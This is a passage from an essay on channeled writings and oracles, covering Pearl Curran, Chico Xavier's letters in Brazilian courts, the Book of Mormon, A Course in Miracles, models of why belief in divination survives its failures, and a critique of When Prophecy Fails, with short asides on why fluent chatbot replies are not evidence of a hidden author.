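The helpers composed sentences without realizing it, so a medium's sincerity is weak evidence about who composed the text. Defenders of channeled texts therefore often argue that the person could not have written the text, so somebody else did. Followers of Joseph Smith have argued this about the book he dictated, and followers of Helen Schucman about the book she took down.

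Pearl Curran, a St. Louis housewife, had dropped out of high school in her first year. From 1913 she produced poems, novels and other prose that she credited to Patience Worth, supposedly a seventeenth-century Englishwoman. Walter Franklin Prince, a minister and psychical researcher, studied her at length and concluded in 1927 that psychologists must either radically revise their idea of the subconscious or accept that there was a cause that worked through Curran's mind without originating there.

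Curran's school record is weak evidence of what she could write at thirty, because by then she had had about fifteen years to read and listen. In 1919 The Saturday Evening Post published a story under her own name, about a young woman who takes on the personality of a spirit. One of Patience's novels takes place in Victorian England, long after Patience supposedly died, so her knowledge also needs explaining. Psychologists and skeptics who have studied the writings agree that Curran invented Patience.

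Chico Xavier, Brazil's most famous medium, published more than 400 books over sixty years and credited them to spirits. That is about one every eight weeks, which is remarkably fast but possible, since the romance novelist Barbara Cartland wrote more than 700. He also wrote thousands of letters to bereaved families in the names of their dead relatives. The argument that he couldn't have composed these letters rests on their content rather than his output, because families recognized names and details that they thought he couldn't have known.

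Some of the letters were presented in court. In Goiânia in the late 1970s, a judge acquitted a young man of killing his friend after considering a Xavier letter in which the dead friend called the shooting an accident. The judge who first ruled on Jair's letters cited a 1980 case in which a man accused of killing his wife, a former Miss Campo Grande, was acquitted because of a Xavier letter. If a jury acquitted him, that explanation is a guess, because Brazilian jurors don't explain their verdicts.

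In Jair's case the prosecution wanted to use the letters as evidence, and the defense objected. The first judge admitted them, partly because the defense could question Jair. But Jair denied composing the letters, and nobody could cross-examine Conrado. In October 2025 the Superior Court unanimously ordered the letters removed from the file. It held that there is no solid scientific evidence of communication with the dead, and that belief in spirit writing is an act of faith, which is the opposite of proof. Because jurors don't explain their verdicts, the judge must keep unreliable material away from them, whichever side offers it.

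Brazilian lawyers had disagreed for years about whether courts should admit the letters. *Mortos não são testemunha* ("The dead are not witnesses", 2023) opposes admitting them but notes a growing legal literature in favor. Didier Jr. and Braga, in *Carta psicografada como fonte de prova no processo civil*, argue that using one in a civil case is unlawful, in part because it violates religious freedom. The Superior Court ruled more narrowly that the letters are worthless as evidence but not illegal. Police may therefore follow one up as a tip, and what they find is not automatically tainted.

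### The argument in odds

The calculation used for the accusation against B works here too: multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Suppose the odds that a spirit wrote a given text are one in a million before you read it, and that the text is 1,000 times likelier if a spirit wrote it than if the medium did. Then

(1 / 1,000,000) × 1,000 = 1 / 1,000.

Although the text is strong evidence for the spirit, the odds are still a thousand to one against it. The argument from incapacity is flawed because it rests only on how unlikely the writer was to produce the text. It leaves out how unlikely the spirit was before the text was considered, and how likely a spirit would be to write this particular text.

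The ratio of 1,000 may be far too high, because people forget where they learned things. Suppose a spirit would include a particular correct name in a letter half the time, and a medium guessing blindly would produce it once in 2,000 attempts, which gives the ratio of 1,000. If there is also a 5% chance that the medium once heard or read the name, forgot doing so, and wrote it down, the probability of the name appearing without a spirit rises to about 0.05 and the ratio falls to about 10. The ratio can't exceed 20 while that 5% chance remains, however unlikely a blind guess is to be correct.

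Jair's letters show how easily such a route can exist. He said he didn't know who Tibere was, but his mother, who had been sitting beside him when he first wrote, told him it might be the family who owned the football ground. The prosecution's theory is that the gunman mistook Conrado's car for that of a man named Tibery. Local people could have suspected the same thing within four months of the killing, and the police recorded Jair's account only seven years later.

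It is uncertain whether a moving hand can reach memories that conscious recall can't. In *Expression of nonconscious knowledge via ideomotor actions* (Gauchou, Rensink and Fels, 2012), blindfolded volunteers answered yes-or-no questions with a planchette that their partner had secretly let go of. They did much better than chance on questions where they thought they were guessing, which seemed to show that the hand can reach such memories. When Dienes and Moga repeated the procedure with a pendulum in *Expressing unconscious general knowledge using Chevreul's pendulum* (2021), the advantage vanished. Skeptics would be unwise to rely on the original result, and they don't need it, since a forgotten name can come to mind in the ordinary way.

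Selection matters as much as memory. If, to use invented figures, one person in 100,000 has an unsuspected gift for fluent automatic composition and ten million people try it, about 100 will succeed, and the public will hear only about them. The chance that one particular housewife, Curran, would write a novel through a Ouija board was then one in 100,000. But we are discussing her because she succeeded, and it was practically certain that somebody would. This reasoning works only if a rare human being could produce the text.

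### What defenders can reply

A believer can reject the starting probability of one in a million. Someone who already thinks spirits often communicate might start at one in ten, and the same text would then raise the odds to 100 to one in favor. This reasoning is mathematically sound, but it also means that an astonishing text can strengthen an existing belief in spirits without giving an outsider enough reason to adopt it.

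Defenders can also combine cases. Two independent texts, each with a ratio of 1,000, would bring one in a million up to even odds, and a third would make the spirit a thousand times likelier than not. But this calculation requires the texts to be independent, and if Xavier had a rare gift that explains his first book, the same gift largely explains the other 400. Letters from different mediums would be better evidence, provided that each contained a fact that no living person in contact with the medium knew, and that somebody had recorded the letter before anyone checked the fact.

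Kruse replies that the ideomotor effect might explain how the planchette moves and why the players feel they aren't moving it, but that it doesn't explain the messages' content, originality or speed. He has recorded more than 50 sessions, mostly with his wife, and in one sample minute the planchette spelled 20 characters. He asks why two people apparently can't produce meaningful answers this way on purpose unless they agree on the words first.

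He is right that a theory of muscle movement doesn't explain composition, but the evidence from the Finnish helpers fills much of that gap. When one boy was asked why he did not type with everyone, the typed reply was that not everybody knew how, and that he wanted people to understand him correctly. In the controlled tests, nothing he typed with a helper could be traced to knowledge the helper lacked. Most likely, an adult composed a fluent, original answer in a child's voice and sincerely believed it was the boy's. Of Prince's two options, this supports revising our idea of what people can compose without knowing it. Kruse's question about speed is still fair, and researchers could answer it by asking pairs of players to improvise deliberately.

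### "I could not have written this"

A chatbot can surprise its user in the same way. Someone who asks for a poem about a dead parent and gets a moving one within seconds may conclude that something beyond people wrote it, because they could not have written it themselves. They may well be right about their own ability, but the model's training text includes the work of a vast number of poets. Defenders of Curran had to deny that she had read enough, whereas nobody doubts that developers trained the model on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. We should expect such a program to write fluently, quickly and on many subjects, so these abilities give us little reason to believe in a hidden spirit rather than an ordinary language model. Users also share their most uncanny replies and forget the dull ones, and some of what impresses them comes from their own prompts.

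When a chatbot's answer seems to show knowledge of a private detail, the user can apply the two-picture method by asking again in a new conversation, with the system's memory switched off and the detail left out. If the detail no longer appears, it probably came from the user.

AI exceeds its users in many ways, such as writing in languages they don't speak and producing working code faster than they can read it. In some fields it now exceeds everyone, and has proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. The evidence for this is that the proofs pass checks that don't depend on who wrote them. The user's inability to write such a proof is not further evidence, because someone who could not have written a correct proof of a hard theorem usually could not have written a convincing wrong one either.

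## How groups turn dictated pages into scripture

Some of Pearl Curran's readers believed that a spirit had written her novels, but no church formed around the novels. Joseph Smith dictated the Book of Mormon in the late 1820s, and it became the scripture of a new church. The psychologist Helen Schucman took down *A Course in Miracles* from an inner voice between 1965 and 1972, and thousands of readers treat it much like scripture. All three credited the words to someone else, so that claim alone can't explain why only some of the texts became scripture.

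In *Revelatory Events*, Taves (2016) looks for the explanation in the people around the writer. Taves, a scholar of religion at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compares Smith and Schucman with Bill Wilson, who cofounded Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) after an ecstatic experience in a hospital in 1934. She argues that in each case the sense of a guiding presence emerged from the interaction between a founder with unusual mental abilities and a few early collaborators, who had motives of their own. She states at the start that she rules out supernatural causes. Because members tell their founding story knowing how it ended, she uses the earliest documents to see how events looked to people who didn't yet know the outcome.

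All three groups Taves studied succeeded. Without failures such as Curran's for comparison, she can show how each group came together but not which steps were necessary.

### The first listener

Schucman worked for William Thetford at Columbia University's medical school, and they often clashed. In June 1965 he told her that there must be another way for them to get along, and she agreed to help him find it. That October an inner voice began dictating with the words "This is a course in miracles, please take notes." She filled about a page and called Thetford in a fright. According to *Publishing History of A Course in Miracles* (Jesseph, 2006), he suggested that she continue and meet him at the office early the next morning. For the next seven years she took notes in shorthand and read them to Thetford, who typed them.

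Schucman thought of herself as an atheist, questioned her own sanity and relied heavily on Thetford for support. A different boss might have sent her to a psychiatrist, and the notes might have ended there. Thetford also influenced the text by putting questions to the voice, and some of the answers became part of the Course, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *A Course in Miracles Timeline*. Towards the end of her life, Schucman said of the material, "I know it's true. I just don't believe it." Thetford seems to have found it easier to accept.

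The speaker's identity was unclear from the pages alone. Schucman identified the voice as Jesus, but when she and Thetford showed some early pages to Hugh Lynn Cayce, he believed that his late father, the psychic Edgar Cayce, had something to do with them. In *History of the Manuscripts of A Course in Miracles*, Kenneth Wapnick agrees that the early pages sound like Edgar Cayce and explains that Schucman had been reading Cayce's work. Wapnick, a psychologist, joined the circle in 1973 and accepted Jesus as the source. Judith Skutch, who had wide contacts in the New Age movement, did the same two years later, and her foundation published the book in 1976.

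Smith told his family, his first listeners, that an angel had led him to ancient golden plates buried in a hillside, and that the Book of Mormon was his translation of them. In an earlier article, *History and the Claims of Revelation* (2014), Taves reviews the evidence that his followers believed the plates were solid objects. Some of them lifted the plates in a box or felt them through a cloth. The book's first edition also included statements by two groups of witnesses, one of three men and one of eight. The eight testified that they had handled the leaves "with our hands" and seen the engravings (Book of Mormon Central, *Why Did Hiram Page Remain Faithful to the Book of Mormon?*, 2021). David Whitmer, one of the three, stressed that he had seen the plates but not touched them (*Empirical Witnesses of the Gold Plates*).

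The statements let readers who had never met Smith rely on the word of eleven other people. But all eight men in the larger group were Smiths or Whitmers by birth or marriage, so a skeptic could reasonably count them as fewer than eight independent witnesses. Smith's uncle Jesse, a strict Calvinist, wrote that his nephew had "eyes to see things that are not".

Taves assumes, for the sake of argument, that no ancient plates existed and that Smith was not a fraud. She suggests that he made a set of plates himself and sincerely believed that God would turn them into the ancient record, somewhat as a Catholic priest believes that God acts on the bread at Mass. Sonia Hazard theorizes that Smith had come across printing plates, according to Origins' *Joseph Smith Discovers the Gold Plates*. Taves's theory is hard to test, but part of it doesn't depend on what Smith actually had. In a comment on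 Juvenile Instructor's *Reflections on Taves's Revelatory Events, pt. 1* (2018), she argues that people became insiders by agreeing that God had ordered Smith to keep the plates hidden. Boyer's villagers, by contrast, trust the pebbles because everyone can watch them fall.

### Editing the words of Jesus

In the preface to the Course, Schucman wrote that the published text contained "only a few minor changes". In 1999, during a copyright lawsuit, people linked to the defendant secretly took an earlier version from an archive, copied it and put it back. That version and a still earlier one were online by the end of 2000. Perry (2023) recalls that students of the Course had a simpler life when they had one version and believed it was almost exactly what Schucman had heard. With the earlier versions available, they could see that the editors had changed far more than anyone had suspected.

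Wapnick, who spent over a year going through the text with Schucman, describes many of the changes and says she checked each decision with Jesus. They took out messages meant only for her and Thetford, along with some bad puns on Freudian terms. The voice had given 43 principles of miracles, which grew to 53 as Schucman retyped them. Thetford liked round numbers, so the editors moved three elsewhere to leave 50. A fragment of verse that Schucman couldn't finish as a poem went into Chapter 27. Three paragraphs were left out by accident because two pages had stuck together.

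He also insists that nobody in the circle considered every word sacred, since Jesus had supplied the meaning and Schucman the language. Plutarch's Theon defended Apollo's bad verses in the same way. If Jesus supplied only the meaning, the editing is easy to defend, but the preface had led many readers to believe that he supplied the words too.

Supporters of the earlier text appeal to the same voice. *What Is the Original Edition* argues that Jesus put Thetford in charge of all changes, and that Thetford wanted only to correct typing errors and remove personal material. Jesseph replies that the instruction was only meant to stop Schucman from fussing over details, and that she and Thetford were both satisfied with the published book. Both sides agree that Jesus dictated the Course, so that belief can't settle which version readers should use.

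The publishers therefore had to make one version official. Frequencies' *A Course in Miracles* (2011) describes a copy that looks like a cross between a college textbook and a hotel Bible, with a yellow sticker advertising it as the only complete Course. In the early 1990s the editors numbered the sentences like Bible verses, so that readers of any translation could find the same passage. Schucman also received poems and shorter prose from the same voice, but neither she nor the Course's readers gave this material the same authority.

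### The dispute over Hiram Page's stone

Followers who claimed to speak for God were a more immediate threat to Smith than a variant text. In the summer of 1830, a few months after he organized his church, his close associate Oliver Cowdery commanded him in God's name to erase a sentence from its statement of beliefs and practices. Smith traveled from Pennsylvania to New York and, with some difficulty, talked him out of it. In September he learned that Hiram Page, one of the eight witnesses, had been receiving revelations through a stone. A member later remembered "quite a roll of papers". The Joseph Smith Papers' *Revelation, September 1830–B* reports that Cowdery and the Whitmer family believed Page's revelations.

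The historian Steven Harper points out in *Historical Context and Background of D&C 28* that Smith could hardly object to the method, because he had used seer stones himself, both for revelations and in translating the Book of Mormon. Smith also encouraged others to use such gifts, Harper adds. The style of Page's text didn't mark it as false either. Ezra Booth, who later left the church and attacked it in print, wrote that it had the "most striking marks of a Mormonite revelation". Smith judged the text against existing scripture, which had become the standard for new messages, and complained that its contents contradicted the New Testament and the revelations he had already issued.

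At first Smith planned only to talk with the members until their next conference. When he saw how many supported Page, he dictated a revelation addressed to Cowdery. According to this text, only Smith was to receive commandments and revelations for the church, "even as Moses" had. Cowdery could teach under inspiration but could not issue commandments, and he was to tell Page privately that the messages in the stone came from Satan.

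This was circular, since the rule that only Smith's revelations counted came in one of Smith's revelations. A firm believer in Page's stone could have rejected the rule. But on 26 September the conference appointed Smith to receive and write revelations for the church, and Cowdery read aloud the document he had tried to change. He soon left on a mission to the American Indians that the same revelation had assigned him. Notes to the Joseph Smith Papers' *Minutes, 26 September 1830* cite a member's later recollection that Page's stone was "Broke to powder" and his papers burned, although other people have claimed to own the stone.

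After the vote, the rule no longer rested only on Smith's word, because members who had believed Page had helped choose Smith. Page lost his standing as a receiver of revelations, but he stayed loyal to the Book of Mormon and was still regarded as one of its witnesses.

### Charisma and office

The sociologist Max Weber used the word *charisma* for a quality that leads followers to treat someone as having superhuman, or at least exceptional, powers. A prophet may feel called by God, but charismatic authority in Weber's sense lasts only while followers recognize it. It is unstable because another gifted person may appear, as Page did, and because every leader eventually dies.

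Weber called the usual solution *routinization*. Followers who want the group to survive turn the personal gift into traditions, rules and positions. In the clearest form, which he called charisma of office, people believe the gift belongs to the position rather than to the person who holds it. For example, a Catholic priest can give a valid sacrament even if he is a bad man.

The conference of 1830 began this conversion in Smith's church. Its members still believed in his personal gift, but they attached it to a role that others could later fill. Under the revelation to Cowdery, Smith would hold his position until God appointed "another in his stead". The revelation gave no way to recognize that successor, and several men claimed the role after a mob killed Smith in 1844. Presidents of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints still hold the title of prophet, seer and revelator.

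Schucman refused to become a charismatic leader and withdrew from public life after the Course came out. Thetford didn't want to lead either. Wapnick set up a teaching foundation in 1982, but it couldn't control the many other teachers. The most famous of them, Marianne Williamson, reached a mass audience through *The Oprah Winfrey Show*. Study groups form and dissolve without central direction. The World Religions and Spirituality Project uses the sociological term *audience cult* for this kind of following, whose members read or listen but don't join a single organization. In 2007 three longtime students founded what became a school in Denver because they thought other groups were diluting the teaching.

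This looseness comes partly from the Course itself, which tells readers to find their own "Internal Teacher" and says it is not intended to start a cult. That makes it difficult to establish an official interpreter. The publisher has kept control of the official wording but gained little control over how readers interpret it, which shows that the first kind of control does not guarantee the second.

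### A founding text with a weaker claim

AA grew out of the Oxford Group, a Christian movement whose members set aside quiet time to receive guidance from God. Wilson and Bob Smith, a doctor in Akron, Ohio, met through the group in 1935, and Christianity Today's *Hidden Gospel of 12 Steps* describes the group as their only spiritual mooring at the time. AA later separated from the group and called itself "spiritual rather than religious". *Spiritual Rather than Religious* (1988) treats that phrase as the key to AA's approach.

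Wilson said that he had asked for guidance before drafting the Twelve Steps and that the words came quickly. But the book that contains them, *Alcoholics Anonymous*, was not presented as dictation. Members argued over the drafts, and the 1939 edition was subtitled as the story of how more than one hundred men had recovered from alcoholism. Even so, the main text has barely changed in later editions, though many of the personal stories have been replaced. A group can evidently treat a text as nearly unchangeable without believing that a god dictated it.

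Useful content and a committed group may therefore be enough to give a text authority when people can see results. A newcomer to AA meets people who used to drink and now don't. Readers have no comparable way to check the Book of Mormon's history of ancient America or the Course's claim that the material world is an illusion. The attribution probably adds most to texts like these, because it gives people a reason to accept what they can't confirm for themselves.

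If God dictates to one member, he might also dictate to another, and the group must then decide between them. AA mostly avoided this problem, though it had inherited the idea of divine guidance. The history *Changed by Grace* treats AA's Traditions, the principles by which its groups govern themselves, as guards against the misuse of that idea. The second Tradition locates ultimate authority in a loving God "as He may express Himself in our group conscience", which in practice means discussion and voting. This spread guidance so widely that nobody could use it to give orders. Smith's church instead reserved guidance for one man.

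These contrasts suggest that attribution has an effect, but they can't isolate it. People join AA to stop drinking rather than to learn the history of the world, and the three groups also differ in many other ways.

### Writing in sand before witnesses

At a Chinese spirit-writing altar, several people produce the text together from the first character. Two usually hold the stylus, though only one is said to be possessed. Each task, down to leveling the sand, has a name, and a group can train someone new when a member leaves. These groups start with formal offices for much of the work that Smith's church had to formalize later.

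The arrangement also makes a reader's additions and misreadings easier to catch, because others at the altar hear each character as it is announced. Schucman's notebooks had no such check. When she read them to Thetford, she sometimes skipped passages or dictated sentences that weren't in them. But listeners at the altar can only check the copying. The group could still be shaping the message, since everyone there shares ideas about how the god should sound and, as the Ouija players and the facilitators showed, people can guide a pointer toward a meaningful message without knowing it.

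Members believed that printing and distributing the messages earned merit, so publication was part of the religious practice. Spirit writing spread during the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) even though the law prohibited it. With so many altras, each devoted to its own deity, no single conference could decide who might receive messages. Editors later selected from the messages, and some texts entered large collections such as the *Daozang jiyao*, an anthology of Daoist scriptures. By the late 1920s some spirit-writing societies had constitutions and bylaws like those of civic associations. Governments registered a few of the larger societies, but in 1928 the Nationalist government banned two of the largest.

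### Christensen's objection

Christensen (2018) criticizes Taves in *Playing to an Audience*, writing as a believing Latter-day Saint. He complains that she never tests her assumption that Smith created the Book of Mormon, and that she doesn't have to because her secular readers share it. Drawing on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, he asks for standards that don't belong to either side, such as how accurate a theory is and how many puzzles it solves.

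Christensen argues that, by those standards, Taves neglects the most important evidence, the contents of the Book of Mormon. Its story begins in Jerusalem in the reign of King Zedekiah, around 600 BCE, whereas neither the AA book nor the Course claims to be ancient. Scholars can therefore check it for details that only an eyewitness could have known. Christensen thinks Taves avoids this test by describing all three books as large and complex. He also questions one of her main sources for Smith's talent as a storyteller. Smith's mother recalled that young Joseph spent evenings describing ancient Americans, down to the animals they rode. But she dictated this memory about twenty years later, no other record describes him telling such stories as an adult, and the Book of Mormon doesn't describe anyone riding an animal.

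The point about Smith's mother weakens Taves's account of how Smith composed the book, and so does a doubt Taylor Dean raises in a review of *Revelatory Events* for *Reading Religion*. Dean admires the historical chapters but distrusts psychological diagnosis of the dead, such as Taves's proposal that Smith and Schucman were highly hypnotizable.

Her account of the groups is less open to dispute, since little of it depends on who composed the text. A believer and a skeptic can agree that Cowdery sided with Page and that a conference then appointed Smith. The tests Christensen recommends concern the age of the Book of Mormon. Even a decisive result would not explain why people trusted the book in 1830, because most of the scholarship he relies on is far more recent. Anyone who runs such a test should also count the details that don't fit and estimate how many would fit by chance.

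In her comment on Juvenile Instructor, Taves says criticism from Terryl Givens, a Latter-day Saint scholar, led her to distinguish the covered object from the ancient plates that believers pictured under the cloth. According to The Christian Century, another Latter-day Saint scholar, Richard Bushman, uses her work to help explain why the plates continued to matter, while leaving their origin open. Christensen can still object that Taves chose to exclude God from the explanation, though she is open about that choice.

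### A different text for every user

Smith's church and the Course's readers each had a shared text to argue about, but chatbot users generally don't have one. Because chance and earlier messages affect each reply, two people who ask the same question usually read different words. Any student of the Course can look up a numbered sentence, but a chatbot user can't look up another user's answer unless somebody has saved and shared it.

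AI output usually has no gatekeepers either. Users can get messages at home, as Hiram Page did from his stone, but no conference meets to object to them. A developer influences its model's replies, but it doesn't declare any of them binding on all users, and it may replace the model within months. No council can therefore impose a mistaken reply on everyone. But a user who reads a strange reply alone has no one like Thetford to discuss it with, and no attendants who witnessed it.

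If the earlier cases are a guide, most people will use chatbots as oracles rather than treat their output as scripture, so authority will attach to the system and not to particular passages. But a model often gives many users similar answers in different words, so a shared doctrine could spread without a shared text. Where a group does make scripture from AI output, we should expect someone to have saved particular transcripts, someone to have edited them, and a rule about who may add more. A large, lasting movement whose members all relied only on private transcripts would be evidence against this prediction.

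## Why belief in an oracle survives its errors

*A Course in Miracles* makes few claims that a reader could quickly check, but people often consult oracles and perform rituals for results they can soon see. Taizu, the first emperor of China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644), told a local god that he would ruin its shrine unless rain fell within three days. According to the chronicle, it rained. About three centuries earlier, a magistrate had made a similar threat to another god, but the surviving record omits the outcome. Hong (2022) tells both stories in *The Evolution of Ineffective Technologies in Human Societies* while explaining why people keep using methods that don't work. Missing outcomes like the magistrate's are a large part of the explanation.

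### A model of belief in a method

Hong and Henrich built a mathematical model of when people will overestimate a method such as divination. The people in the model are fairly sensible. They weigh the evidence for and against the method, and use it when it seems worthwhile.

The model represents each person's belief as a *beta distribution*, a curve over all the possible success rates from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on α, which measures the evidence for the method, and β, which measures the evidence against it. The mean, α / (α + β), is roughly how often the person expects the method to work. Someone who starts with α = 1 and β = 1 considers every success rate equally likely, so the mean is 0.5. One success raises α to 2 and the mean to 2/3. The more evidence a person already has, the less one further case changes the mean.

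Evidence comes from the person's own experience, from what others report and from what others do. If people see others consulting the oracle, they count that in its favor, and if they see others staying away, they count that against it. To decide whether to consult it themselves, they draw a random value *p* from their curve and go ahead if

*p* × *b* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *b*,

where *b* is the benefit of success and *c* is the cost. A person who is unsure will therefore consult on some occasions and not on others.

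Hong and Henrich simulated this over many generations. Each new person starts with a prior belief, learns from some members of the previous generation, and then gains experience of their own. In the runs they report, the method's true success rate was 0.1. The average belief settled at 0.11 with a starting α of 1, at 0.22 with an α of 10, and at 0.34 with an α of 20. The prior continues to affect belief despite the evidence because every generation starts with it again. It may be an inborn intuition, but a community can also teach it. Hong and Henrich cite Margaret Mead's finding that, among the Manus of Papua New Guinea, adults were more prone to magical thinking than children.

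People in the model don't compare the method with doing nothing. They count a success whenever the desired outcome follows, so if an illness usually clears up by itself, a sacrifice will have a high success rate even if it cures no one. When Yi adults said that divination and magic work 64% of the time on average, they may have been counting quite accurately, but they may not have compared that rate with how often the same outcomes occur without divination or magic.

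Hong asked Yi participants to rate a diviner who correctly predicts the sex of 50 out of 100 unborn babies. More than half called this diviner's ability mediocre, and more than a quarter called it high or very high. Fewer than 15% thought that someone guessing would get 50 right, and most expected a much lower score. A person who expects a guesser to get 20 right would see 50 as evidence of ability.

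### Failures that nobody reports

Several things keep people from talking about an oracle's mistakes. They tend to forget cases that contradict what they believe, and diviners advertise their successes. Where everyone relies on divination, complaining about a wrong answer can also look like an attack on a shared custom.

Predictions of an unborn baby's sex provide an unusually clean test, because guessing is right about half the time. Hong and a colleague collected such predictions from Chinese historical texts, from oracle bone inscriptions to local gazetteers, and found that about 90% were correct. If half of all predictions came true and writers recorded every success, they must have left out about eight of every nine failures. Some writers may instead have invented successes or changed predictions afterwards. Dreams were even easier to invent, since an emperor could announce that his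 mother had dreamed of a dragon while pregnant with him.

In the simulation, hiding failures raised the average belief, but the published figures are unreliable. According to the text, people hid 0, 30% or 60% of failures. The graph's caption lists average beliefs of 0.26, 0.19 and 0.32 but labels them 13%, 0 and 0, and the same mistake appears in Hong's dissertation. Presumably the average was 0.19 with full reporting and 0.32 when people hid 60% of failures. Only the direction of the effect is reliable, with beliefs closest to the truth when people reported every failure.

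Suppose a method works 10 times in 100, and a person who starts with α = 1 and β = 1 learns about it only from reports. Consulting costs 1 and a success brings a benefit of 5, so consulting is worthwhile if the method works more than 20% of the time.

| What happens to the 90 failures | Successes counted | Failures counted | Mean belief | Worth consulting at that mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People report all of them | 10 | 90 | 11/102 = 0.108 | No |
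| 60% go unreported | 10 | 36 | 11/48 = 0.229 | Yes |
| 60% pass for successes | 64 | 36 | 65/102 = 0.637 | Yes |

In the model, people act on a random draw instead of the mean, but this changes little. Someone who hears about every failure would consult the oracle about once in 200 opportunities, while someone who reasons in the same way but never hears about 60% of the failures would consult it about two times in three.

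Counting a method's mistakes as evidence for it is much worse than ignoring them, and vague answers make this possible. When King Croesus was thinking of invading Persia, the oracle at Delphi told him that a great empire would fall. His own empire fell, so the oracle could still claim to have been right.

Clients don't always accept vagueness. Some Nuosu complained to Hong about diviners who said things that could fit anyone, such as that the client had red clothes or got headaches. A precise statement is more likely to be wrong but makes a much better story if correct. A diviner told one Chinese client about an elbow broken at age five, which the client doubted until their mother confirmed it. A diviner who makes many precise guesses will eventually get one right, and people will repeat that one.

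A method can also look good by luck when people have many to choose from. Suppose it rains half the time within a week of any ritual, and people in a region have tried each of 20 rituals four times. The chance that at least one ritual has a perfect record is about 72%. Hong makes this point about Chinese rainmaking, where people judged each ritual separately. They could report every failure, drop the rituals with bad records and still end up trusting one that does nothing.

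### What other people's behavior reveals

If a child is seriously ill and the sacrifice costs one chicken, parents may consult a diviner they hardly believe in. Suppose the benefit is 20 times the cost, so a success rate of 5% would be enough to justify the visit. The well-informed person in the table, whose mean belief is only 0.108, would now consult a diviner about 99% of the time, and someone completely convinced would do so every time. A newcomer who watches them can't tell the skeptic from the believer, and may conclude that everyone has great faith in diviners. If this raises the newcomer's own belief, the newcomer's visits will mislead the next generation.

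The effect in the simulation was fairly small. With a true rate of 0.1, the average belief was 0.092 when the benefit was 5 times the cost, 0.145 at 10 times and 0.136 at 20 times. At the lowest ratio, only about 11% of people used the method, and the others' absence counted against it. (The settings listed for this run match those for the suspected 0.19 above, which is another reason not to rely on that caption.)

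It is often sensible to learn from what people do, because paying to consult a diviner is better evidence of belief than praise, which is free. But people go wrong when they ignore how little a consultation costs compared with what is at stake. Hong and Henrich do not establish how much weight real people give to their own experience, to stories and to other people's behavior, so their model shows that these processes can inflate belief, but not how much each one does so among the Yi or anyone else.

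### Explanations that protect the method

When an oracle's failure is too obvious to hide, people have to explain it. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard recorded in 1937 how the Azande explained wrong verdicts from their poison oracle. Hong lists their explanations: the wrong variety of poison, poison that was too old, a broken taboo, angry ghosts or sorcery. Evans-Pritchard called these *secondary elaborations*. With each one, people could attribute the error to that particular consultation and keep trusting the oracle.

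Other groups explained failures in similar ways. The Santal of South Asia planted twigs to find out where a witch lived. When the results disagreed, they suspected that the witch was hiding and took the disagreement as further evidence of witchcraft. The Turkana of East Africa blamed a failed raid on its leader if he had ignored the divination.

The Yi check an egg reading against the cracks in a sheep's shoulder blade, which protects both methods from being discredited. If the cracks are unfavorable, the client drops the proposed sacrifice, so the egg reading is never tested and the second diviner appears to have caught a mistake. If the patient recovers after an approved sacrifice, as most patients do, both diviners get the credit.

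Making excuses for a failed prediction can be rational. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. The psychologist Samuel Gershman has argued that someone who strongly believes a theory should often blame something else when it fails. But Hong points out that the theory should still lose a little credibility each time.

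A single error can give a believer little reason to doubt an oracle. Suppose a villager is 95% sure that an oracle is genuine, meaning that it answers yes-or-no questions correctly unless something spoils the procedure. The villager thinks that something spoils 40% of consultations and makes their answers random. A genuine oracle would then be wrong 20% of the time, and a worthless one that always answers at random would be wrong 50% of the time. After one wrong answer, the villager's belief that the oracle is genuine should fall from 95% to about 88%, while the probability that something spoiled that consultation should rise from 40% to about 93%.

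Each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the oracle is genuine by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and each right answer multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If the oracle is worthless and the villager hears about every result, the odds fall below even after 14 answers, seven of them wrong. But if half of the wrong answers go unreported, the villager hears about two right answers for every wrong one. Together, those three answers multiply the odds by 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 1.024, so belief no longer falls overall. Excuses alone only delay the loss of faith, but excuses combined with enough unreported failures can prevent it.

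Unlike the Azande's angry ghosts, Neptune was something astronomers could look for. They had calculated where to point their telescopes, and finding nothing there would have counted against the excuse.

### The flying saucers that did not come

Most oracles make many small mistakes that only a few people notice, but Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area, made one large mistake in public. She said that extraterrestrials had told her, through automatic writing, that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. Their book about it, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), became a classic of social psychology.

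In their account, the group had tried only briefly to recruit people and had avoided most reporters. No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members then eagerly took this to the press. The psychologists explained the change by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. People who had given up a great deal for the prophecy couldn't easily admit that it was false, and winning converts would reassure them that it was true.

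*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) disputes almost every part of this account. Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, used Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, which became available in early 2025, according to the history site Bunk. He found that Martin's group had been recruiting for months. In April and May 1954, the messages were already telling her to spread the news. That August, her follower Charles Laughead, a physician, sent the prediction to more than fifty editors and publishers. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did.

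Kelly also shows that the psychologists interpreted similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery lots, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. When Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half on 18 December, the book presents it as energetic recruiting by the group.

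The most damaging evidence concerns Riecken, whom the group called Brother Henry and considered spiritually important. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed and told him, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe." Riecken came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin then wrote the message that called off the flood. Nobody can know whether she would have written it without him. Kelly concludes that Martin later recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped.

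Some of Kelly's evidence is weaker than the rest. Some of his examples of early recruiting date from 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive for a first appointment, so Festinger could have counted them as responses to disappointment. That explanation doesn't fit the letters and messages from the spring and summer. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a journalist at The Debrief who reports that not everyone thinks Kelly has completely overturned the older view.

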